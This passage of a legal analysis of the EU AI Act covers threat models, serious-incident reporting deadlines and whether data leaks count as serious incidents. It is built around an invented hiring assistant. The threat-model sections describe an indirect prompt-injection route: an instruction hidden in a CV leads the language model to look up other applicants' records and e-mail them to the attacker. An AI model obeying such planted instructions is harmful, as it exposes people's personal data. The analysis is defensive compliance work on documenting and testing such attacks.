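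Spain's AI supervisor is more direct. In its cybersecurity guide, last revised on 10 December 2025, AESIA (2025) tells providers to develop a rigorous threat model that covers all possible attack vectors and matches the risk analysis under Article 9. It recommends that the threat model record, for each combination of person, asset and vulnerability, who does the work, who answers for it, and whom to consult and inform. The provider should also list the known weaknesses of the chosen type of AI model and document the measure it took against each.

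The guide's chapter on the technical file is less clear. For point 2(h) it lists the cybersecurity plan, the assets and the people who work with them, and the vulnerabilities and controls for each family of attack, but not the threat model itself. Under the guide, the file should also connect each technique to the risk it reduces and the vulnerability it addresses, which the five-line list does not do. So AESIA treats the threat model as work the provider must do, and most of its results as content for the file.

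The guide is not binding, even in Spain, and AESIA planned to update it once the Omnibus passed. It may still influence European guidance, because AESIA's web page introducing the series, *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, states that the Commission's working group will use the Spanish guides as a basis for the European ones.

Under the new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. The product and the manufacturer's processes must satisfy that law's essential requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity issued under it must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The rule dates from 2024, and according to recital 19, the European Union repeated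 it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

On this route, the manufacturer must assess the product's risks in light of its intended purpose, foreseeable use and operating environment, and the assets to be protected. It must keep the assessment up to date and include it in the technical documentation. Recital 77 of the AI Act adds that, for high-risk AI, the assessment should consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. A provider on this route will therefore have written most of a threat model, even if the document is not called one.

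A legislator can sensibly accept compliance with a stricter regime as proof of compliance with a looser one, so the law's acceptance of either route does not mean that a provider on the ordinary route must do the same. The Cyber Resilience Act route may also be unavailable to the recruitment assistant. The Act, whose main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, covers products and the remote processing they depend on, and a tool sold purely as a web service probably falls outside it. Even where the route is available, it satisfies only the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so the provider must still meet Article 9 and the accuracy and robustness rules.

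No provision requires a document called a threat model, and an authority would have no good ground to fault a provider for using another title or layout. But a bare list of measures is unlikely to satisfy Article 11. For each attack that could seriously harm people, the file should show officials how the attack would work, which measure should stop it, what evidence shows that the measure works, and what risk remains. It is still unclear how detailed this account must be. Some authorities may accept a paragraph per attack, while others may expect a full diagram. The guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 that the Act requires from the Commission could narrow this range, as could the final wording of clause 12 of the standard or the first decision in which an authority rejects a file.

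### A threat model for the recruitment assistant

The invented provider's list of five measures shows why the route of an attack matters. Version 1.0 of the assistant sent only standard messages, such as invitations to interview. Version 1.1, released on 14 February 2028, lets the language model write replies to applicants' questions and look up what it needs in the applicant database. An outsider can now obtain other people's records by hiding an instruction in a CV. The file reader passes the CV's text to the language model, which treats the hidden instruction as an order and fetches the records, and the e-mail module sends them to the address in the application.

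None of the five measures reliably breaks that chain. Encryption and two-factor login keep strangers out of the database, but the assistant already has permission to read it. The filter catches only some planted instructions, as any filter would. The e-mail module accepts the attacker's address because the attacker has applied for a job, which puts the address in the database. The last penetration test, in November 2027, covered a version that could not write its own replies. An official who read only the list of measures would think the product was well protected, and would need a description of the attack route to see that the attacker can choose an address the e-mail module trusts.

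A short threat model for version 1.1 could look like this:

| Part | Entry | Place in the Annex IV file |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Applicants' CVs, contact details and scores; the ranking; the ability to send mail in the employer's name | Points 1 and 2(c) |
| Entry points | Uploaded CVs; applicants' questions; recruiters' accounts; new releases of the licensed model | Points 1, 2(a) and 2(c) |
| Attackers | An applicant who wants a better rank; an outsider who applies only to get a document read; a recruiter looking beyond their own vacancies; someone who tampers with the supplier's model | Points 3 and 5 |
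| Route to a leak | Planted instruction, then database lookup, then e-mail to an address the attacker supplied | Points 3 and 5 |
| Defences | Each reply can draw only on the record of the person asking; a recruiter confirms any message about more than one applicant; the filter and address check remain | Point 2(h), with the recruiter's role under 2(e) |
| Tests | 500 CVs with planted instructions, run on every new version; a separate attempt to fetch a second person's record | Point 2(g), dated and signed |
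| Remaining risk | A planted instruction may still improve the applicant's own rank; recruiters check the shortlist | Point 5, with a warning in the instructions for use under point 1 |
| Review | Before any change to what the assistant can read or send | Points 2(f) and 6 |

The most valuable entry is the limit on what each reply can draw on, because it works even when the language model follows the attacker's instruction. The filter helps only if the model never sees that instruction. The tests should treat the two differently. If the model follows planted instructions in 15 of the 500 CVs, the provider learns how often the filter fails. The attempt to fetch a second record has to fail every time, because a single success would put the whole database within reach.

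The review entry would have mattered in February 2028. The provider recorded version 1.1 as a minor change, which it may have been in lines of code. But the update gave the language model a database lookup and unrestricted use of e-mail, which created the route that the attacker used three weeks later. Punzi and colleagues' questions for providers of recruitment tools include how often the provider re-evaluates the severity and likelihood of the risks in its threat model, and a review held only on a fixed annual date would have missed this change.

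The researchers' checklist also asks about "white-fonting", which means hiding text in a document by colouring it to match the background. A provider that first sells a hiring tool in January 2028 will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen instructions hidden in CVs, because that question was published in November 2026. The CEN-CENELEC draft also defines indirect prompt injection, the general version of the attack.

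This attack's place among the five in Article 15(5) is less certain. It fits "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" fairly well. It fits awkwardly with confidentiality attacks as the draft defines them, because the draft's examples concern training data, model parameters and system prompts rather than the records a system handles in daily use. Those are only examples, and AESIA gives a closer one, in which legitimate users extract the queries of earlier users. The provider should describe the attack once, by its route, and not omit it because it partly fits two categories.

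A threat model split across ten points of the annex is hard to follow. Article 11 does not prescribe a layout, so the provider can keep the threat model in a single document and refer to it from each point. Access to a single document is also easier to restrict, which addresses much of the security objection to writing the threat model down.

### Leaks without an attacker

Suppose nobody had planted anything. An unsuccessful applicant asks why she was rejected, and the assistant attaches the ranked list of all 300 candidates to its reply. The applicants suffer much the same harm as in an attack, but Article 15(5) does not apply, because it concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" and she only asked about her own application.

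The boundary is not always clear. AESIA reads "third parties" broadly to include a provider's own staff who have inappropriate access and legitimate users who use the system for unlawful purposes. A recruiter who coaxes the assistant into revealing another department's applicants might therefore count. But someone must still be trying to misuse the system, and nobody is doing so in the case of the rejected applicant.

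Article 15(4) comes closer. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Recital 75 suggests mechanisms that interrupt a system safely when something abnormal happens. But the assistant might show no abnormality, since the ranking is correct, the reply is polite and the e-mail module works. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance, and a provider could argue that nothing disrupted the assistant's performance here. An authority could reply that sending a confidential list to a stranger is an error in any ordinary sense of the word. That reply seems right to the extent that the system's specification forbids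 such messages, so the provider has a good reason to write the prohibition down.

Article 9 applies more directly to the case because it does not require an attacker or a fault. The provider must consider the foreseeable risks to fundamental rights when the employer uses the system as intended, and answering applicants' questions is an intended use. Recital 37 of the Omnibus supports this reading, since it lists unpredictable model behaviour and vulnerability to third-party attacks as separate risks.

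The risk was foreseeable, because a system that can read every record and send mail to outsiders may at some point send the wrong record. The provider's best objection would be that it had tested the assistant thoroughly, that the model had never attached a list of candidates before, and that no one can predict every strange output of a language model. All of that may be true of this particular message, but Article 9 does not require the provider to predict each output, only to identify the risk. The exception for risks beyond the provider's reach does not help either, because the provider could have reduced this risk by designing the assistant to limit what each reply can draw on.

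In the file, the accidental leak belongs under point 3, which covers foreseeable unintended outcomes, and under point 5 with the rest of the risk analysis. The access limit is already listed under point 2(h) as a defence against attackers, and the provider can refer to it from points 3 and 5. Tests made up only of attacks would miss leaks that ordinary questions cause. Besides the 500 manipulated CVs, the provider should therefore run several hundred ordinary questions from applicants, some vague and some angry, and check whether any reply contains another person's data.

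Providers that rely on a standard are the most likely to miss this risk. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines a cybersecurity incident as any event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or its assets, without mentioning an attacker. But it defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", and its stated aim is to support Article 15(5), so a provider could follow it and still have analysed only hostile behaviour. Even a final version would give no presumption of conformity with Article 9, and the draft tells providers to use it together with the other AI Act standards. The obvious one to pair it with is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, which also went out for comment in May 2026 and is unfinished.

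The Cyber Resilience Act leaves a similar gap. Its essential requirements make manufacturers protect the confidentiality of the data their products process, which is broad enough to cover some accidental disclosures. But Article 42(3) of the AI Act deems a provider compliant only with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A company whose tool qualifies must still analyse under Article 9 what the system might disclose on its own, and include the result in its technical documentation.

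## When and how a serious incident must be reported

A threat model concerns harm that might happen. When a high-risk system does cause harm, Article 73 obliges its provider to tell the authorities, but only if the event is a "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), an AI system's incident or malfunction is serious if it brings about any of these outcomes, whether directly or indirectly:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
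- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption, in how it is managed or how it runs, that is both serious and irreversible;
- someone breaches a duty that EU law imposes in order to protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

A single outcome is enough. The Omnibus left this definition and the text of Article 73 as they were in 2024.

Most of the official explanation of these words comes from the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025. The Commission had missed the 2 August 2025 deadline that Article 73 set for the guidance. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, and Interoperable Europe, a Commission platform, listed incident reporting among the subjects of guidance planned for 2026. By early December 2026 the Commission had published nothing further. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation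 on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank that reflects the July amendments, still lists the text as a draft. The page also dates the reporting duty for Annex III systems from December 2027, which supports the view that no provider currently has to report incidents involving a system already on the market.

Providers should use the draft with some caution. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* labels it a working document of the AI Office that does not prejudge the Commission's final decision. The draft is also unfinished. Several lists end in an empty placeholder, and a sentence on when a provider should involve its notified body breaks off after the word "if".

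### Incident or malfunction

The Act does not define "incident". In its draft guidance, the European Commission describes one as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or to maintain the performance the provider stated in the technical documentation. Examples of either include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The Commission advises against drawing a strict line between the two terms, so it should rarely matter which one applies.

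The reference to the technical documentation means that the file also sets a standard for judging whether a system has malfunctioned. The hypothetical provider of the recruitment assistant wrote that its shortlists match experienced recruiters' choices in 84% of cases. If a new release of the licensed language model lowers that figure to 65%, the assistant has malfunctioned by the provider's own standard. A provider could reduce this exposure by making weaker claims in the file, but a system that fails to do what its provider intended has malfunctioned even if it meets those claims.

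A system that works exactly as its provider built it is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant ranks applicants with career breaks lower because past recruiters did so, and therefore shortlists far fewer women. Because its performance has not deviated, a provider could argue that no incident has occurred under the Commission's own definition. Yet the draft lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity as a reportable case, and does not require that a fault caused the exclusion. The example is probably the better guide, because a reporting system that ignored discrimination when the software worked as built would miss most discrimination.

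### From the malfunction to the harm

The words "directly or indirectly leads to" require a causal link. The European Commission proposes treating a malfunction as causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. A human decision in between does not break the link. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis based on the result, and the patient suffers. In another, a lender refuses a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable.

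Under the draft, human oversight does not shield providers from the reporting duty, even though a recruiter confirms every shortlist that the assistant proposes. If the assistant discards qualified candidates because of their ethnicity and the employer considers only those who passed, the assistant has indirectly caused the exclusion.

The draft limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors. The Act does not contain this limit. A recruiter who approves 300 rankings without reading them is misusing the assistant in a way any provider could foresee. If the recruiter instead exports the ranking, sorts the spreadsheet by the wrong column and rejects the best candidates, the error occurs outside the system. Many cases will fall between these two, and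 providers have an interest in calling a user's mistake unexpected.

A near miss is not a serious incident, because the definition requires that one of the outcomes has occurred. If a recruiter notices that the assistant has rejected every applicant over 50 and corrects the list before anyone receives a refusal, the provider should fix the fault but, on the plain wording, does not have to report it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose framework the Commission tries to follow, classifies events that could have caused harm as "AI hazards", separate from incidents.

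### The four outcomes

The European Commission draws on its guidance on medical devices to interpret serious harm to health. Such harm can include a life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, a stay in hospital, or surgery to prevent such an illness or impairment. It can also include a psychological disease that prevents someone from carrying out significant activities of daily life. A rejected applicant's severe depression could in theory qualify, but it would be very hard to show that it would not have occurred without the assistant's ranking.

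Critical infrastructure means the assets, networks and systems needed to provide an essential service, such as electricity or water. The disruption must be serious and irreversible, and the second condition excludes far more incidents than the first. Under the draft, disruption of social and economic activities can be serious, so almost any large power cut would meet the first condition. Examples of irreversible disruption include physical infrastructure that must be rebuilt, contaminated water, patient records that cannot be restored, and a substation that takes years to replace. If a faulty AI system blacks out a city for a day and engineers then restore supply, the provider does not have to report it under this heading, although a death during the blackout would bring the event under the first outcome. Article 73(9) narrows the duty further for some operators that already report under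 other EU laws.

The word "serious" does not appear in the fundamental rights outcome. The Commission nevertheless reads it narrowly, on the ground that Article 73 covers only serious incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. Under the draft, a provider should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The examples are all of discrimination:

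- a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender;
- a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods;
- a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of particular backgrounds.

The Commission's draft also describes a system that rations electricity using a proxy for household income and so cuts off poorer areas. A provider therefore cannot avoid the duty to report by showing that its software never processed the protected characteristic.

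On this reading, if the assistant rejected one applicant because of her ethnicity, that would not be a reportable incident, even if it clearly breached equality law. Neither Article 3(49) nor Article 73 contains a large-scale condition, and a court could reject it. The most disputed question about the definition is whether a leak of personal data can meet it.

Harm to property is serious if the damage stops the owner from using the thing for its purpose. The repair cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price, or €5,000 for a €100,000 lift, but it is not decisive. The property's cultural value, the permanence of the damage and its effect on people's livelihoods also count. For the environment, the draft refers to EU laws on environmental liability and environmental crime. The relevant factors are the initial condition of the area, the extent and duration of the damage, and whether nature can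 recover.

### The deployer's part

A deployer will often notice a problem before the provider does, as the employer does in the example. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the relevant market surveillance authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The employer noticed the leak on Monday 6 March and told the provider on Tuesday, so it met that limit if it called by the same time of day. The same article requires a deployer to suspend use of a system when it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights.

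The authority should therefore hear of the incident from both the employer and the provider, which makes it harder for the provider to stay silent. But the duty requires a personnel department to decide whether an event meets a definition that lawyers dispute. An employer in doubt would do better to pass on the facts and let the provider decide whether the event meets the definition.

If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's duties under Article 73 apply to the deployer with the necessary changes. Under the draft, the deployer can treat the provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. The changes would have to be considerable, because an employer that rents the assistant as a web service cannot examine its code or correct it. The employer can still report what happened, keep its own records and stop using the product.

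### When the clock starts

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents immediately and sets outer time limits that depend on the outcome. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", even if its investigation is unfinished. If someone has died, suspicion of a causal relationship is enough.

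| Event | Latest report | Last day if the clock starts on Monday 6 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | Wednesday 8 March |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Thursday 16 March |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days | Tuesday 21 March |

The more severe the incident, the sooner within the 15 days the provider must report it, so a provider that finds a grave fault on the second day cannot wait until the fifteenth. The Act has no rules for counting days, so the EU's general regulation on time limits, Regulation 1182/71, should apply. Under that regulation, the day of the event does not count, and a limit of two days or more must include at least two working days. If the provider learned of a disruption on Friday 10 March, the two-day limit would end on Tuesday 14 March.

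It is less clear whose knowledge starts the reporting period. Article 73 counts from the day when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the employer's knowledge counts whenever the employer notices first, the 15 days for the leak (assuming it is reportable) began on 6 March and end on 21 March. If "where applicable" refers only to a deployer that has to report in the provider's place, the 15 days began on 7 March and end on 22 March. In its draft, the European Commission counts from the provider's awareness in one paragraph and from that of the "provider/deployer" in another.

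Counting from the later date, when the provider learns of the incident, makes more sense. Otherwise, an employer that kept a discovery to itself for three weeks would put the provider in breach before the provider knew about it. However, the wording also allows the earlier date, when the employer finds out, and a provider loses almost nothing by working to it. The provider can also write the 24-hour limit into its contracts with employers and record the hour each warning arrives.

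A provider may also dispute what it was aware of. An engineer who sees an odd e-mail in a log has noticed an event, but may not know that it harmed anyone or that the harm meets the legal definition. The draft reporting form has separate fields for the date someone detected the incident and the date the manufacturer became aware that it was reportable, which suggests that the Commission accepts some interval between the two. Relying on a long interval would be risky, because a provider could delay its awareness by postponing its legal analysis, and an authority is unlikely to let it benefit from that.

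### The two-day limit for widespread infringements

Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests. The infringement must either affect people living in at least two Member States other than the one where the act took place or where the provider or responsible deployer is based, or be committed by the same operator in at least three Member States at once.

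Read literally, Article 73(3) applies the two-day limit to any widespread infringement. The European Commission applies it only to widespread infringements that are also serious incidents. This fits the rest of the article, since paragraph 1 requires reports only of serious incidents.

Software providers could easily overlook the two-day limit. If the assistant disadvantages women, and employers in Germany, France and Spain all use the same version, the provider may have two days to report instead of 15. The definition covers any EU law that protects individuals' interests, and equality law plainly does, although the draft's examples of "collective interests" (environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions) do not resemble a job applicant's interest in fair treatment. A provider that sells in several countries should plan on two days for any discrimination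 caused by the product itself rather than by one employer's settings.

### What the report contains

The draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has five sections:

- **Administrative information** covers the authority, the dates, the type of report, the outcome concerned, the contact details, and any report already made under another law.
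- **The AI system** covers its registration number in the EU database, its name, intended purpose and software version.
- **The incident** covers what went wrong, the effects, the likely cause, the estimated number of users affected and the remedial action taken.
- **The provider's analysis** covers preliminary findings, further investigations, root causes, and whether the risk assessment is still adequate.
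- **General comments** are optional remarks.

Article 73(5) lets the provider send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. The form therefore distinguishes initial, follow-up, combined initial and final, and final reports. An initial report on the assistant might state that the e-mail module sent 12,000 applicants' records to one address, that a hidden instruction in a CV is the likely cause, and that the provider has switched the module off and will report again on a named date. One version of the final report is for an incident that turns out not to be reportable, in which the provider gives the reasons, so a provider can report a suspected incident and withdraw the report later. The form also states that submitting it is not an admission that the system failed or caused the incident.

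Some fields are a poor fit for this kind of software. The form has fields for serial, batch and firmware numbers, and the word "manufacturer" in the field on awareness suggests that it was modelled on product legislation. It has no field for the general-purpose model the system runs on, though for the assistant that may matter more than the version of the provider's own code. It also has a field for the number of users affected, but the people harmed by a hiring tool are applicants, who never use it. A provider could truthfully enter five recruiters for a leak that exposed 12,000 people. Since the Commission treats scale as decisive for fundamental rights, the final form ought to have a field for the number of people harmed. Until then, the provider should include that number in the description of the effects.

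A guide from Spain's supervisor, AESIA, also sets out the procedure for reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk of the incident and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, and the European Commission expects it to answer any enquiry within 24 hours. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

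The draft interprets "altering" broadly. It includes updating software, replacing hardware or changing settings in the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools, and changing log files or decision-making algorithms in any way that makes the sequence of events harder to reconstruct.

A provider can stop a continuing leak and still preserve the evidence. The ban ends when the provider informs the authorities, and nothing requires it to wait for permission. On Tuesday 7 March the assistant's provider could copy the running version, its settings and its logs, tell the authority in a short message that it is about to disable the e-mail module, and then disable it. One could argue that an emergency fix is not an "investigation" and so needs no prior notice, but the message takes only ten minutes to write, so there is little reason to rely on that argument.

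The licensed language model is harder to preserve as evidence because its supplier may replace or retire the October 2027 release during the investigation, and Article 73 does not bind the supplier. The provider should therefore ask the supplier on the first day to keep that release available, and would be in a stronger position if the contract already required it.

### What the authority does

The market surveillance authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures under Article 19 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers products that present a serious risk. These measures can include a withdrawal or recall. If the provider reports the leak on the last day, 21 March, the authority has until 28 March. Seven days is a short time to assess a complicated system, particularly from an incomplete first report, so the authority may often start by demanding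 the technical file or imposing a temporary restriction.

The authority must also notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not the authority has acted. When the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. The Commission's draft has only a heading and a few words on how the Commission will then alert authorities in other countries, though this alert may be the most valuable step in the procedure for a product sold across the EU.

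The provider reports to the authorities of the Member States where the incident occurred or, if it does not know the exact location, where the deployer has its place of business. This rule is easier to apply to a product in a fixed place, such as a lift, than to a web service. If an employer in Austria uses the assistant on servers in Ireland and harms applicants in Germany, the incident arguably occurred in all three countries. Article 73 refers to "authorities" in the plural, so the safe course is to send the same report to the authorities in each country.

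### Reports to the AI Office

Providers under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, such as a model developer that sells its own hiring tool, must report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 75(1a), which the Omnibus added. The same deadlines and duties to investigate apply. The recruitment assistant's provider still reports to a national authority.

The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the Member State where the provider or its legal representative is located. This may not be the country where people were harmed. If a developer with a representative in Ireland sells a tool that discriminates against job applicants in Poland, only the Irish authority is guaranteed the information under the new paragraph. The Polish authority might learn of it from the employer, because recital 31 of the Omnibus leaves deployers outside the provider's corporate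 group under national supervision. The provider's account would then go to the AI Office and the employer's to the Polish authority, and the two would need to compare them.

### Logs and what they can reconstruct

Investigating a serious incident depends on records that already exist when the investigation starts. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how the system operates. It specifies minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the input that produced a match, only for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, the provider decides which events are relevant.

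Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be ample for the leak, which the employer discovered within weeks of the February update, but it may be far too short for discrimination, which often becomes visible only when someone compares a year or more of hiring decisions. The provider must keep the technical file for ten years, but it could lawfully have deleted the individual rankings by then, and data protection law gives it a reason to do so.

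Logs that meet only the minimum also leave gaps. A mail server's log would show that the assistant sent 12,000 records on a certain date, and a database log would show the lookup, but neither would show why the assistant did it. To find out, an investigator needs the text that the language model received, including the CV, together with the model's output and the commands that followed. The model's supplier may hold some of this material, but it is not the provider of the high-risk system and has no duty under Article 19. The provider can obtain those records only if its contract gives it that right.

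Even complete logs show the sequence of events but not the cause, because a language model does not record its reasons in a form that anyone can read. The provider can test a suspected cause on a copy of the system. It could submit the CV 100 times with the hidden instruction and 100 times without it, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. If the copy releases records in most runs with the instruction and in none without it, the provider has established much more than the "reasonable likelihood" that Article 73 requires. The provider cannot run this test without a saved copy of the right version.

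### Fines

Providers with poor technical documentation can be fined under Article 99(4) up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article covers providers' obligations under Article 16, which include meeting the documentation requirement and keeping the file. For SMEs and, since the Omnibus, small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €3 million, while a company with the same turnover and 2,000 employees risks up to €15 million. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, such as invented test reports, can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

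Article 99(4), which sets the €15 million maximum fine, does not list Article 73, so a provider that misses the deadline for an incident report does not directly face that maximum. The penalty depends on national law, because Article 99(1) requires Member States to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. Article 99(4) does list the deployer's obligations under Article 26, so on the face of the Act a deployer that fails to warn the provider risks a higher fine than a provider that fails to warn the authority.

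A provider that fails to report a serious incident as Article 73 requires may also breach other obligations. Article 16 requires providers to have a quality management system that includes procedures for reporting serious incidents, so a company without such procedures breaches that article. Article 16 also refers to Article 20, which requires a provider that learns its system presents a risk to investigate immediately and inform the authorities. A provider that conceals a serious incident will usually have breached Article 20 too, while one that reports honestly but five days late has probably breached only Article 73.

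For systems under the AI Office, Article 75c(4) allows the Office to impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". A model developer that fails to report an incident with its own hiring tool can therefore be fined up to 3% of its turnover, while a competitor that built the same tool on a licensed model faces the penalty set by its national legislature.

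A provider that reports an incident can still be fined for the fault that caused it. But when authorities set the amount, Article 99(7) requires them to consider how they learned of the infringement, in particular whether the provider notified them, as well as how far it cooperated and what it did to reduce the harm.

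## Whether a data leak counts as a serious incident

The deadlines matter only if the recruitment assistant's provider has to report the leak, in which the assistant e-mailed 12,000 applicants' records to an outsider. Of the four outcomes in Article 3(49), the leak could only fall under point (c), the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and the applicants' property was not damaged.

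Article 3(49) does not mention data leaks, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on whether they count as serious incidents. On the narrow reading, the provider normally has to report a leak only if it leads to further harm, such as illness or discrimination. On the broad reading, a leak of personal data is normally a serious incident in itself, because people have a fundamental right to the protection of their data.

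### The case for the narrow reading

Article 3(49) lists harms and does not mention unauthorised access or loss of confidentiality, terms that EU legislators use when they mean them. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, for example, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission cites that definition and notes that it does not apply to the AI Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models does cover security breaches, with a five-day reporting limit for serious ones such as the theft of model weights.

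Research on incident reporting offers some support for treating safety and security separately. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety work protects outsiders from the AI system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. A safety report usually starts from a harm and a model failure. A security report starts from an attacker, a victim and the weakness the attacker used, and it needs far more information about the attacker. Article 73 resembles a safety law because it lists harms.

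Other laws already require companies to report leaks, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, answered "always" in its *Consultation Response* (2025) when the Commission asked whether a GDPR breach notice is equivalent to a report under Article 73. AFME could not think of an incident outside the existing reporting rules except infringements of fundamental rights, and it called reports of those duplicates.

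If every leak counted, authorities might also receive more reports than they could use. BSA (2025), an association of business software companies, warned that a duty to report every minor fault in a model would make the system noisy, costly and worse at spotting serious incidents. The Commission's draft would count interference with Charter rights only if it is significant and large-scale, a threshold that the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes as high. Both associations want authorities to concentrate on grave cases and companies to report each event once, but neither argues that a leak can never count.

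### The case for the broad reading

Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data, and Article 1 of the GDPR lists protecting that right among its aims. Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires anyone who processes personal data to ensure appropriate security, including protection against unauthorised processing and accidental loss. Article 32 requires technical and organisational security measures that match the risk.

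Article 32 binds both the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the example, the employer is the controller, and the provider is a processor if it runs the assistant as a web service. If either company's security falls short, that company has infringed an obligation under EU law intended to protect a fundamental right, as point (c) describes. Article 3(49) includes harm caused "indirectly", so the harm still counts if it depended on the attacker's decision.

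Parts of the Commission's draft support this argument. The Commission equates fundamental rights with those in the Charter, which include data protection, and expects that Article 73 reports may overlap with GDPR notices "when there is a 'personal data breach'". Its consultation questionnaire also asked for up to five examples of events that fall under both laws. These passages would make little sense if a leak could never be a serious incident, though they are compatible with the view that a leak counts only when it causes further harm.

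The draft also gives an example of a privacy infringement, in which an insurer's risk-scoring tool infers people's genetic predispositions from their pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums without their consent. This example involves misuse of data and unequal treatment, not a leak.

Among law firms, A&O Shearman comes closest to the broad reading. Its article *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) gives "privacy violations" as an example of what financial companies would still have to report under the AI Act, but repeats the large-scale threshold. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) infers from the draft's examples that the Commission envisions a broad scope, and advises companies to align their reporting with GDPR processes. Neither firm says that a data leak alone counts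 as a serious incident.

Article 73(9) gives supporters of the broad reading a good answer to the complaint about duplicate reports. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the article limits its reports to infringements under point (c). The legislature therefore foresaw the overlap and chose to keep the reports on fundamental rights. AFME asked the Commission to extend the exemption to rights infringements that the GDPR covers, which would be unnecessary if Article 73 already excluded those infringements.

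The two reports also serve different purposes. A GDPR notice informs a data protection authority of one employer's leak, while an Article 73 report goes to the authority that supervises the product, which can order a correction for every employer that uses it. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) similarly contrasts the EU's laws on essential services, which focus on whether a service is compromised, whatever the technical cause, with the AI Act, which focuses on whether AI caused the failure.

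The fear of too many reports is harder to assess because nobody knows how many leaks will involve high-risk systems, though they will be a small fraction of all data leaks. Pustozerova and colleagues found relatively few documented attacks on AI systems outside the laboratory and cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. They also describe a growing number of incidents involving AI agents, so the numbers may not stay low.

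### Whether a successful attack is an incident or malfunction

On either reading, a leak counts only if an "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system led to it. A provider could argue that an assistant has not malfunctioned when it obeys an instruction that a criminal has cleverly hidden, just as a lock is not defective merely because a skilled burglar opened it.

This argument is difficult to make under the draft guidance, which treats a system as having malfunctioned if it does not perform as its provider intended. The provider intended version 1.1 of the assistant to answer applicants' questions, not to post other people's records to a stranger. Article 15(5) also requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation by outsiders, so a system that fails to do so falls short of a legal requirement.

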